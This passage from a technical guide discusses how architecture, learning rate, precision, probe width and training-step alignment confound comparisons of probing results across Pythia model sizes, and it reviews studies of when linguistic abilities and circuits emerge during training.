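In the table, width is the number of values in an activation vector. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and a head's dimension is the width divided by the number of heads in the layer. The parameter counts exclude the input and output vocabulary tables. The last column is the 299.9 billion training tokens divided by the parameter count.

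| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Head dimension | Peak learning rate | Precision | Non-embedding parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 32 | 1.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | fp16 | 1,189,888 | 252,034 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 1.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | fp16 | 4,739,072 | 63,281 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 1.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | fp16 | 18,915,328 | 15,854 |
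| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 6.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | fp16 | 85,056,000 | 3,526 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | fp16 | 302,311,424 | 992 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 3.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | bf16 | 805,736,448 | 372 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | fp16 | 1,208,602,624 | 248 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | fp16 | 2,517,652,480 | 119 |
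| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | fp16 | 6,444,163,072 | 46.5 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | fp16 | 11,327,027,200 | 26.5 |

Biderman and colleagues published parameter counts for the eight original sizes. The counts for 14M and 31M follow from the architecture. With *L* layers and width *d*,

$$N = L(12d^2 + 13d) + 2d$$

where 12*d*<sup>2</sup> is the number of weights in one layer's matrices and the other terms count biases and normalization. The formula reproduces all eight published counts exactly.

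Neighbouring Pythia models always differ in more than size. The 31M and 70M models come closest to differing in size alone, with the same number of layers and heads, the same learning rate and the same precision. They differ only in width and in the head dimension and starting weights, which depend on width. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and 16 heads, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers and 32 heads, but the learning rate differs within both pairs. A trend across all ten sizes is more convincing if it also appears within these three pairs.

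### Depth and attention heads

Depth doesn't rise steadily with size. The 410M model has 24 layers, the 1B model has 16, and the 1.4B model has 24 again. Layer 12 is the last layer of 160M, the middle of 410M, three quarters of the way through 1B and a third of the way through 12B. If syntactic information were easiest to read near the middle of every network, a study that probed layer 12 in each model would find more of it in 410M than in 160M or 1B, and might report that 410M had developed further.

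Comparing layers at the same relative depth, *k*/*L*, avoids most of this problem, but it assumes that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. It is safer to probe every layer and check whether the conclusion holds both at matched relative depth and at each model's best layer. The best layer has to be chosen using separate labelled data, because noise inflates the highest of 36 scores more than the highest of six.

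Another option is to give the probe a learned weighted average of all layers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which retrained the five smallest sizes with nine new seeds each, used this method. It avoids having to choose a layer, but the resulting score can't show where in the network the information is.

Head dimension ranges from 32 to 256, and 1B is again the outlier. It has 128 heads in total, against 384 in both 410M and 1.4B. The number of heads that learn to attend to a verb's subject might well drop at 1B and recover at 1.4B even if the models handled subjects equally well. A probe on a single head's output would also have four times as many inputs at 1B as at 410M.

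Heads in different Pythia sizes also differ in how finely they can represent position. Pythia marks positions by rotating pairs of values within each head, each pair at its own speed. EleutherAI's configuration files apply this rotation to a quarter of the head's dimensions, which gives four speeds in a 14M head and 32 in a 1B head. Researchers studying single heads should therefore check their results on the output of whole layers, and on 410M and 1.4B, which have the same number of layers and of heads per layer.

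### Learning rate and starting weights

The peak learning rate falls from 10<sup>−3</sup> in the three smallest models to 1.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> in the two largest. Pythia's optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the learning rate roughly sets how far a weight can move in one step. A weight in the 70M model can therefore move about eight times as far per step as one in the 12B model.

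The difference in learning rate matters most for measures of change between checkpoints. One such measure is the subspace angle between the directions that two probes use, which is small when the information sits in nearly the same place. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the angle between consecutive checkpoints roughly follows the learning-rate schedule. If the angle were smaller in 12B than in 70M, the cause could be 12B's lower learning rate rather than large models settling on their representations early.

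Dividing the change by the learning rate is only a partial fix, because the starting weights differ as well. Biderman and colleagues list two initialization rules, which draw weights from normal distributions with standard deviations

$$\sigma_{\text{in}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5d}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{out}} = \frac{2}{L\sqrt{d}}$$

The starting scale is σ<sub>out</sub> for the matrices that write a layer's result back into the activation vector and σ<sub>in</sub> for the others. In 70M, σ<sub>in</sub> is 0.028 and σ<sub>out</sub> is 0.0147. In 12B, σ<sub>in</sub> is 0.0088 and σ<sub>out</sub> is 0.00078. At the peak learning rate, one step can move a typical σ<sub>in</sub> weight by about 3.6% of its starting scale in 70M and 1.4% in 12B. For a typical σ<sub>out</sub> weight, the figures are about 6.8% in 70M and 15% in 12B. Relative to their starting scale, some parts of the large model move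 more slowly than in the small one and others move faster, so no single factor corrects for the learning rate.

The initialization also affects the step-0 baseline. The σ<sub>in</sub> rule keeps a matrix's output at about the same scale whatever the width. The σ<sub>out</sub> rule scales each layer's contribution by 1/*L*, so the sum of *L* independent contributions shrinks as 1/√*L*. By this estimate, untrained activations at the top of a 36-layer model are about 2.4 times smaller than in a 6-layer model. A probe with a penalty on large weights, or a test that adds noise of a fixed size, will therefore behave differently on the two models even before training. Rescaling the activations to unit variance, separately for each model, layer and checkpoint, removes most of this effect.

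The 12B model may not have followed the published initialization rules. The configuration file for 70M-deduped specifies both rules, but EleutherAI's file for 12B specifies neither, and GPT-NeoX's usual default is a fixed standard deviation of 0.02. The step-0 checkpoint can settle this, because the standard deviation of its σ<sub>in</sub> matrices should be near 0.0088 if 12B followed the published rule.

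In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how much the learning rate alone could shift the timing of development. They studied the readout, the output table that turns the last activation vector into a score for every token, and broke its weights down into features, which are directions that many tokens share. They trained 31M-parameter models on Pythia's data from identical starting weights, changing only the readout's learning rate. The median feature was strongest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate.

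A fourfold change in the learning rate shifted this date by a factor of two. If whole networks behaved the same way, which these runs don't test, Pythia's eightfold range in learning rate could shift dates by a factor of about three between the smallest and largest models. This estimate rests on one run per setting at one small size, so it is only a guide to which timing differences deserve suspicion.

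### The 1B model's precision

According to the README copy at Ecosyste.ms, every model trained mostly in fp16 except pythia-1b, which used bf16. Both formats store a number in 16 bits, but bf16 has fewer significant digits and a far wider range than fp16, whose largest number is 65,504. EleutherAI switched formats because the 1B model's loss jumped late in training under fp16 and they could not repair the run.

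The number format can also affect which batches a model learns from. To keep small gradients from vanishing in fp16, the training software multiplies the loss by a large factor. If a gradient then overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the factor. A model trained in fp16 can therefore miss an occasional batch that another size learned from. These skips are probably too few to matter for most probes, but they are exceptions to the rule that every size learns from every batch.

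The larger risk is misreading a bump or dip at 1B in a plot of probe score against size. The 1B model's depth, head dimension and precision are all out of line with its neighbours', so a bump or dip there would be weak evidence about the effect of size. Researchers should repeat the analysis without 1B and drop any conclusion that depends on it. Running all sizes in 32-bit precision when recording activations also helps, because values that were harmless in bf16 may overflow in fp16.

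The records for the 1B model also conflict. EleutherAI's released configuration for 1B-deduped specifies fp16 and a peak learning rate of 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, whereas Biderman and colleagues report 3.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The configuration may be left over from an earlier attempt, since it lacks the setting for faster attention code found in the 70M and 12B files. Until EleutherAI clarifies which value is correct, the learning rate for 1B is uncertain by about a fifth.

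### A wider model gets a larger probe

A linear probe for 45 part-of-speech tags has 23,085 parameters on the 70M model and 230,445 on the 12B model, where it takes ten times as many inputs. Comparing probe results between the two models therefore means changing the probe as well as the model.

A probe on a larger model has more inputs, so it can memorize more labels. A binary linear classifier with *d* inputs can fit any labelling of *d* + 1 points, except in special arrangements, such as when several points lie on one line. A probe on 12B could therefore fit random labels for 3,000 words, but a probe on 70M could not.

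Scoring on held-out examples catches that kind of overfitting. He and colleagues used only 320 prompts to train a probe with 4,096 inputs on Pythia-6.9B to detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. As a control, they ran the same procedure on random numbers instead of activations, and held-out accuracy stayed near chance. They also kept prompts that shared a noun on the same side of the split, so the probe could not score well by memorizing nouns.

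In many probing datasets, the same words appear in training and test sentences. Greater width then helps a probe even if the model is untrained, because random vectors for different words are closer to perpendicular in more dimensions, which lets the probe tell more words apart. Their typical cosine is about 0.044 at width 512 and 0.014 at width 5,120. A larger model may therefore start with a higher score and keep that advantage throughout training, which looks like better representations at every stage.

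The simplest of several remedies is to compare each model with its own step-0 checkpoint, which has the same width and depth. But the comparison between sizes can depend on how this baseline is used. Suppose that during training, a probe's accuracy rises from 90% to 97% on 12B and from 80% to 90% on 70M. The small model gained more points, but training removed 70% of the probe's errors on the large model and only half on the small one. A study should report the raw scores alongside any adjusted ones.

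Codelength also helps, because it includes the bits needed to describe the probe. Van der Wal and colleagues use a version in which weights near zero add very little, so unused inputs barely lengthen the code, and they report it as a ratio to step 0. From 14M to 410M parameters, the probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose with model size on both syntactic and semantic tasks. The final codelength ratios for syntactic tasks were similar at every size, while on semantic tasks such as named entities the larger models' ratios were 5 to 10 points lower. Judging by F1 alone, larger models represent syntax better, but part of that gain may come from the wider probe. Codelength isn't independent of width either, because it depends on the prior over the probe's weights and on the scale of the activations.

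The third remedy is to project every model's activations down to the same number of dimensions before probing. This makes the probes exactly equal in size, but a random projection lowers accuracy more for wide models. Suppose that two classes in the 12B model lie 3 standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction, so a good probe gets 93% right. A random projection from 5,120 dimensions to 512 shrinks the separation by a factor of √10, to 0.95 standard deviations, and accuracy falls to 68%. The 70M model, which already has 512 dimensions, would lose nothing. Keeping the directions with the most variance does less damage, but it may discard the property of interest if that property lies in a direction with little variance.

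Of the three corrections, only the step-0 baseline is essential to every comparison across sizes, and the codelength ratio already includes it. Projection to several dimensions works better as an additional check than as the main measurement. None of the three corrects subspace angles, whose chance value also depends on width. The angle between a random direction and a 45-dimensional subspace is typically about 73° in the 70M model and 85° in the 12B model, so angle measurements need a separate chance level for each size.

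### Equal steps are not equal stages

Relative to its size, a small model trains for much longer than a large one:

$$\frac{299{,}892{,}736{,}000}{18{,}915{,}328} \approx 15{,}854 \quad (70\text{M}), \qquad \frac{299{,}892{,}736{,}000}{11{,}327{,}027{,}200} \approx 26.5 \quad (12\text{B})$$

At any given step, the number of training tokens per parameter differs by a factor of about 600 between the 70M and 12B models. By step 1,000, the 70M model has trained on 111 tokens per parameter, four times as many as the 12B model reaches by the end of training. If probe scores level off early in 70M and are still rising at step 143,000 in 12B, the larger model may be at an earlier stage rather than learning in a different way.

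The factor of 600 is based on non-embedding parameters, which exclude the vocabulary tables. These tables make up almost three quarters of the 70M model but only about 4% of the 12B model. Including them gives about 4,260 tokens per parameter for 70M and 25 for 12B, a factor of 168. Biderman and colleagues recommend the non-embedding count for most analyses, although the models' names use the total.

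The Chinchilla scaling study's common rule of thumb is that a fixed computing budget produces the best model at around 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, only the 12B and 6.9B models finish anywhere near the recommended length, and the other sizes train far past it. Van der Wal and colleagues note that scores on their benchmarks kept improving with training beyond the recommended 8.2 billion tokens, which matches the rule for a 410M model.

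### The late decline of small models

Small Pythia models improve for a while and then get worse, a pattern researchers call saturation. Van der Wal and colleagues find that benchmark accuracy falls between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M models, most of all in the smallest, but not in the 410M model. These are medians over ten runs per size, so one unlucky seed can't explain the drop.

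Van der Wal and colleagues adopt an explanation from Godey and colleagues (2024), who trace the decline to the output table. The model scores the next token by multiplying its last activation vector by that table. Stack the activations for many contexts into a matrix *H* and call the table *W*. All the scores are then

$$S = HW^\top, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(S) \le d$$

The rank is the number of independent patterns that *S* can contain. A 14M model has to build its scores for over 50,000 tokens from combinations of 128 patterns, but the right predictions for real text vary in many more ways. Under this constraint, the singular values of the weights, which measure how strongly a matrix uses each of its directions, first become more even and then abruptly collapse.

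*PolyPythias* adds evidence that the activations themselves deteriorate. Probe scores for most linguistic tasks hold steady after step 10,000, except in the smaller models. In the 14M model, even small late shifts in the probes' directions can accompany worse scores. But in two of the ten 410M runs, the loss spiked, accuracy dropped suddenly, and the singular values changed in a way that van der Wal and colleagues liken to the same collapse. The other eight runs had the same width and avoided it, so unstable training may be able to produce this pattern even when a narrow output table isn't the main cause.

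Width remains the best candidate for explaining the decline, but Pythia has no narrow model with few tokens per parameter that could confirm it. Overtraining is an alternative, since the models that decline have the most tokens per parameter, but the timing doesn't fit it well. If a fixed number of tokens per parameter triggered the decline, it would come 71 times later in the 160M model than in the 14M model, because the 160M model has 71 times as many non-embedding parameters. But both decline within the same tenfold range of steps. Learning rate can't explain why the 14M model fares worse than the 70M model, because both use the same one.

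Comparing only final checkpoints can mislead a probing study. If 70M has lost some syntactic information by step 143,000, comparing it with 1.4B at that step will overstate how much small models fail to learn, because part of the gap is information that 70M learned and then lost. Reporting each model's best checkpoint alongside its last separates the two effects. It also helps to plot the probe's accuracy alongside the model's own accuracy on the same task. If only the model's accuracy falls, the output table is the more likely cause.

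### Warm-up ends where many abilities begin

The learning-rate schedule has the same shape at every size, which seems like good experimental control but makes it a possible common cause of anything that happens at the same step everywhere. All three of the configuration files cited above set warm-up to 0.01 of 143,000 steps, or 1,430 steps. With η<sub>max</sub> as the peak learning rate, the rate at step *t* is

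$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, \dfrac{t}{1{,}430} & t \le 1{,}430 \\[2ex] \eta_{\max}\left[0.1 + 0.45\left(1 + \cos \dfrac{\pi (t - 1{,}430)}{141{,}570}\right)\right] & t > 1{,}430 \end{cases}$$

The learning rate is at 36% of its peak at step 512, 70% at step 1,000 and almost exactly 100% at step 2,000. Warm-up ends after 3.0 billion tokens, between the checkpoints saved at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

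Several changes occur around that point. Van der Wal et al. find that, across five sizes, most measures move away from their random baseline near step 1,000 and the subspace angle peaks near step 2,000. They cite earlier work that finds induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, forming at about 2.5 billion tokens. They also cite work that finds several mechanisms forming in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens at every size. He et al. find that the readout reorganizes between steps 512 and 1,600 in the 160M, 1B and 6.9B models.

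Models of every size may need roughly two billion tokens to learn these things, or they may change most when their updates are largest, since the learning rate climbs to its maximum over exactly the same steps. Neither the deduplicated suite nor the new seeds in *PolyPythias* can distinguish these explanations. The deduplicated suite helps to rule out an accident of particular batches, but it has the same warm-up, and the new seeds keep the original hyperparameters.

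He and colleagues tested the idea in one more 31M run, with warm-up cut to 715 steps. The median readout feature peaked at the same checkpoint as before. This is some evidence against warm-up as the cause, but the test was weak. Halving the warm-up doubles the learning rate at any given step before 715. In their other runs, moving the peak by one checkpoint took a fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate, so a doubling might shift it by half a checkpoint, which is too little to detect. They also measured the timing of features in the readout, and a probe on the activations might respond differently.

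Researchers who find a change near step 1,000 can run a better test with little compute. A full 70M run took Biderman and colleagues 510 GPU-hours, so the first 3,000 steps should take about 11. Training those steps twice, with warm-up periods of 715 and 2,860 steps and a checkpoint every 50 steps, would show whether the timing of the change depends on the length of the warm-up. Dahiya and Blondin's densely saved 160M run shows how sharp a change is but not what causes it, since it follows only one schedule.

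The learning rate schedule also affects the end of training. A representation that hardly changes in the last 20,000 steps may be stable because the model has finished learning it or because the updates have become small.

### Step, loss or tokens per parameter

Whether a large model learns something earlier than a small one depends on how training time is measured. At the same step, models of every size have seen the same text and are at the same point in the learning-rate schedule. Aligning by step is the only choice that preserves the benefit of the shared data order. Van der Wal and colleagues compared whole trajectories this way and found average correlations between sizes of 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle, even though tokens per parameter vary by a factor of 254 across those sizes. The amount of text could explain this similar pace of development,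 but the learning-rate schedule could explain it equally well.

Aligning Pythia models by tokens per parameter, which is meant to compare them at the same stage relative to their capacity, works badly. The 12B model finishes training at 26.5 tokens per parameter. The table gives the step at which each size reaches that ratio and the learning rate at that step as a share of the model's peak.

| Model | Step | Learning rate, share of peak |
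|---|---|---|
| 14M | 15 | 1% |
| 31M | 60 | 4% |
| 70M | 239 | 17% |
| 160M | 1,074 | 75% |
| 410M | 3,817 | 100% |
| 1B | 10,172 | 99% |
| 1.4B | 15,258 | 98% |
| 2.8B | 31,785 | 90% |
| 6.9B | 81,356 | 46% |
| 12B | 143,000 | 10% |

Aligning checkpoints by tokens per parameter would match a fully trained 12B model with a 14M model that has made 15 tiny updates. It also makes almost any ability seem to appear earlier in large models. If a probe starts to work at step 2,000 in both 70M and 12B, that step is 222 tokens per parameter for 70M and 0.37 for 12B. This alignment is reasonable for neighbouring sizes such as 1B and 1.4B, whose tokens per parameter at the same step differ by a factor of 1.5, but it is misleading across the whole suite.

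Researchers can pair checkpoints of different sizes that have the same loss, meaning they predict held-out text equally well, and test whether they also represent it in the same way. This removes the general advantage of large models, which helps when testing whether size changes the order of learning and not just its speed. The comparison only covers losses that the smaller model reaches, so the later 12B checkpoints cannot be matched with any 70M checkpoint. The paired checkpoints have also trained on different amounts of text, so the comparison loses the benefit of Pythia's shared data order, which is that models at the same training step have seen the same text.

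Early in training, loss is also a poor guide to what the activations contain. When He and colleagues decoded Pythia-1B's step-256 activations with the readout from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages fell by 1.50 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). The same swap at step 512 lowered the loss by 0.15 nats. Two models with equal loss at this stage could therefore differ substantially in what a probe would find, because one model's readout lags further behind its activations than the other's.

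Most probing studies should compare checkpoints mainly by training step, and also by loss when they make claims about the order in which models learn properties. If syntax precedes named entities in every size when checkpoints are compared by step, and still does when they are matched by loss, differences in training speed between sizes are unlikely to explain the order. If a large model is ahead by step but not by loss, it probably learned everything faster, and its lead is not specific to the property being probed.

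## Evidence from one training run per model size

Studies of Pythia models of different sizes have found fairly consistently that several kinds of linguistic information, and several mechanisms that use it, appear at about the same training step in models of very different sizes. Claims that large and small models develop differently have less support, because EleutherAI trained each size only once on each version of the Pile.

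### A probe can succeed before the model answers correctly

He and colleagues asked whether a model's outputs are a good guide to when it learned something. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". At step 1,000, Pythia-1B prefers "is" for this prompt. When they decoded the same activation vector with the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. A token's score is the product of the activation vector *h* and the token's row *w* in the readout. If these become *h*′ and *w*′ at a later checkpoint, the change in score is

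$$h' \cdot w' - h \cdot w = (h' - h) \cdot w + h \cdot (w' - w) + (h' - h) \cdot (w' - w)$$

The first term comes from the activations, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. Someone who tracks only the model's answers sees the sum of all three, while a probe on *h* bypasses the readout.

He et al. ran the singular-or-plural probe described earlier on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and compared its accuracy with the share of the 320 prompts on which the model preferred the right verb. By step 512, the probe was close to perfect while the model was still at chance. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better than chance on the same activations. A probe given only a list of the prompt's words also stayed near chance, so the words alone don't explain the result. They found the same early gap in Pythia-1B.

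The probe is better evidence here than the swapped readout. On Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000, using the final readout raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when the final readout was first rotated to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible, so the gain depended on how the two sets of weights happened to be aligned. The probe, however, learns from labels which direction to read, so its success at step 512 shows that the information was available, but the model may not yet have been using it.

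Finding the gap within one model required early checkpoints but not a shared data order. The shared order matters for comparing the two sizes because it means both had seen the same number of plural subjects by step 512.

### Following the readout from checkpoint to checkpoint

The readout has one row for each of about 50,000 tokens. Tracking a row through training only makes sense if the row always corresponds to the same token, and comparing rows between model sizes requires the models to share a tokenizer. Pythia meets both conditions.

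He and colleagues described each model's readout at 32 checkpoints with a single set of features. They rebuilt the row of token *v* at checkpoint *t*, after centring and scaling, as

$$\hat{x}_v^{(t)} = \sum_f a_{v,f}^{(t)} D_f^{(t)} + b^{(t)}$$

where *D*<sub>f</sub> is the direction of feature *f*, *a*<sub>v,f</sub> is how strongly the token uses it, and *b* is an offset. A token's strength on a feature stays the same throughout training, except that it drops to zero at checkpoints where the feature contributes too little. The feature's direction and length can change at every checkpoint. This makes it possible to follow one feature over time, which is difficult with separate sets of features for each checkpoint because someone then has to match them up.

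To find when the readout changed most, they combined six measures of change, such as how far the features rotated and how much their lengths changed. The combined score placed the reorganization mentioned earlier between steps 512 and 1,621 in 160M, 1B and 6.9B. They then shifted the six measures in time independently of one another, 200 times, to see how often such a peak would arise by coincidence. The p-value was 0.005 for 160M and 1B and 0.04 for 6.9B. They also resampled the features 400 times. The same window scored highest 370 times for 160M and 283 times for 1B, but only 222 times for 6.9B, where steps 9,000 to 28,000 scored highest 134 times. The agreement between 160M and 1B is fairly secure, but it is unclear whether 6.9B shares their timing. Only two of the 32 checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the window, so a difference of a few hundred steps between sizes would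 not show up.

In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features were strong early and then faded, but the share fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues fitted the features again using only checkpoints from step 256 onward. Most other public suites lack the early checkpoints needed for this analysis. Olmo 3 has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, TinyLlama's first one after the start is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps.

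The share of features that stayed strong throughout training also rose with model size, from 7% in 160M to 64% in 1B and 98% in 6.9B. This could mean that larger models settle on their readout sooner, but the trend is unproven because the share depends on the settings of the fitting method. For 160M alone, different settings gave shares from under 1% to 83%. He and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the differences to the models.

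Their probes on the readout rows give a clearer result. They took 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet and trained a probe to recognize each category from the rows. In the 160M model, median accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, rose from 49.9% before the model's training to 87.4% at the end. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. As controls, they used random sets of tokens matched for frequency, length and other surface properties. By step 512, 33 of the 35 real categories scored higher than nearly all of the random sets. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the train-test split lowered the final median only to 84.1%.

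The 1B model has the same tokenizer, so they could repeat the test with the same tokens and labels. The median category became decodable at step 512, and all categories did so between steps 128 and 2,000. They did not run the matched controls on 1B, so these timings are less certain.

### Abilities that appear at the same step in every size

A word such as "lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied when Pythia models begin to represent this difference. They used 504 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair use the same noun, and people rated how related the two uses are on a scale from 1 to 5. For each pair, Rivière and Trott measured the cosine distance between the model's two activation vectors for the noun, then used linear regression to predict the ratings from the distances. Their score is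 *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in ratings that the distances explain. An ordinary probe would be a larger classifier for wider models, but this regression has a single input at every model size.

They tested nine sizes from 14M to 12B at 20 checkpoints, and 14M at all 154. The scores rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000. By step 2,000, the 14M model was already close to its final score of 0.15, while larger models kept improving long afterwards. The final score was 0.524 for 410M and 0.598 for 6.9B, the best of the nine, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people. Scores therefore began to rise at about the same time across sizes, but how much they rose varied a lot with size. The 20 checkpoints include steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 but none between them, so "the same time" is accurate only to within about a factor of two.

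Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, earlier found similar timing for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to perform a given task. One of their tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a candidate circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with those from a prompt that calls for the other name, and checked whether the model still preferred "Mary". They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, using at most 5% of the connections between components. They did this at every checkpoint for models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. For larger models, up to 12B, they measured only performance.

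In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 950 to 3,800. Each type appeared during or just before the rise in performance on the task it supports. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. If so, all Pythia sizes should learn common skills at similar times, because they train on the same text. The results across sizes are consistent with that explanation but can't test it, because the sizes also share their batches and finish warm-up at the same step.

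He and colleagues later pointed out that some scores for attention heads pass through the readout. The readout's main reorganization runs from about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, so a head that seems to appear at 2 billion tokens may have been working earlier, before the readout could express what the head did. This can't fully explain the common timing, because the distances that Rivière and Trott measured come from the activations and change at about the same time.

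Rivière and Trott also checked the timing they found on nine more training runs of the 14M model with different seeds, using all 154 checkpoints from each. Every run improved sharply at similar steps, and the largest changes in attention again fell between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The timing therefore did not depend on one set of starting weights, at least at 14M.

Some learning curves differed by size. On the task with John and Mary, Tigges and colleagues found that models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while 6.9B and 12B improved at about the pace of 160M. They propose a limit on how quickly the necessary heads can form. That would explain why the larger models were no faster, but not why they were slower. The two largest models also have the lowest learning rates in the suite. The comparison uses 70 prompts and one run of each model, so the difference may be due to neither size nor learning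 rate.

### Heads and neurons in small and large models

Two models can have the same ability but carry it out differently. Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that direct attention from "lamb" back to "marinated". In the 14M model they found two, both in layer 3. One of them, head (3,2), gave the disambiguating word an average attention of 0.76 out of 1 at the end of training. When they changed the phrase to something like "friendly sort of lamb", this head mostly attended to "of", because it had been attending to whatever word came just before. Only the other head, (3,1), still attended to "friendly".

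In the 410M model, several heads kept attending to the informative word after the same change, and some did so whether that word was a noun or a verb. Rivière and Trott suggest that larger models may have room for more general heads. This is plausible, but the 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so a search of the larger model is more likely to find a few that pass every test, even if its typical head is no more general.

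They then disabled the heads by zeroing the weights that control where each one attends. At 14M's best layer, disabling the target heads removed 21 percentage points more of the original *R*<sup>2</sup> than disabling other heads in the same layer. In 410M the extra loss averaged 0.7 points across layers, and there was none at its best layer. Other heads in 410M may do the same job, so that losing one matters little, or the heads with the most general attention patterns may contribute little to the measured ability. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

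The heads that perform a task can also change during training. In the 160M model, Tigges and colleagues found that a head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 5 stopped helping to continue sequences, such as from "Thursday" to "Friday", just as one in layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady. Each step's contribution to the name-copying circuit also stayed fairly stable during training in the models they measured, from 160M to 2.8B. A researcher who trained probes on the output of a single head could therefore conclude that the model had lost an ability it still had. Probing the output of the whole layer, and of the layers after it, reduces this risk.

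In an earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined whether larger models represent a property with fewer neurons. They used sparse probes, linear classifiers that can draw on at most *k* neurons, and reduced *k* from 256 to 1, keeping the neurons with the largest weights each time. If a probe still works with one neuron, that neuron alone carries most of the information about the property. They tested more than 100 properties, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations, in seven model sizes from 70M to 6.9B parameters.

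On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, but this varied by property. They used fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people. The number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security", and for some very simple properties, the smallest models used the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may be able to dedicate neurons to rarer properties, which smaller models represent less cleanly. They also suggest that larger models may split a broad property among several specialized neurons. For example, one neuron that responds to all capital letters might be replaced by separate ones for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet.

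The search also has more neurons to choose from in a larger model. The 70M model has about 12,000 of these neurons and the 6.9B model about 524,000, which gives the best single neuron in the larger model an advantage. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because parts of speech did not become much more concentrated under the same search. A more serious problem is that Gurnee and colleagues used the v0 models, which did not all have the same batch size. The analysis needs to be repeated on the current models before anyone relies on the trend.

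The shared tokenizer let them use the same labelled tokens for all seven models, and because the training text was also shared, a property rare for one model was rare for all. They used no intermediate checkpoints, so their results describe only finished models. They suggested following the neurons through training as a next step. Later work on attention heads has shown why that matters, since a component may take on its final role only late in training.

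### Relating an ability to the text already seen

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia's published training order to test whether models do better at arithmetic with numbers that appear more often in their training data. They asked questions such as "What is 23 times 7?", with the first number between 0 and 99 and the second between 1 and 50. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers. They then counted how many times that first number had occurred in the training data up to the checkpoint being tested.

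The table gives the difference in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of the first numbers. Each prompt included four worked examples.

| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
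| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap grew from 13.2 to 75.6 points in the 12B model, while in the 160M model it fluctuated and rose from 2.8 to 8.6. Biderman and colleagues describe a phase change after step 65,000, when accuracy begins to depend on frequency in models of 2.8B and above. The change looks more gradual in the multiplication results, since both larger models already had gaps of about 30 points at step 39,000.

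These numbers measure behaviour, since Biderman and colleagues trained no probes in this experiment. The gap also depends heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, the gap in the 2.8B model shrank over the same period, from 8.8 points to 4.0. The small gap in the 160M model is weak evidence about the effect of frequency, because models under a billion parameters could rarely do arithmetic at all, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong can't do much better on common numbers.

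Frequency may not be the cause even in the large models. Numbers such as 1, 2 and 10 are probably among the most common, and they are also the easiest to multiply by. Knowing the training order doesn't help much with this problem when the numbers are common. If number *i* occurs at an average rate of *r*<sub>i</sub> per step in well-shuffled data, its count by step *t* is

$$n_i(t) \approx r_i t, \qquad \log n_i(t) \approx \log r_i + \log t$$

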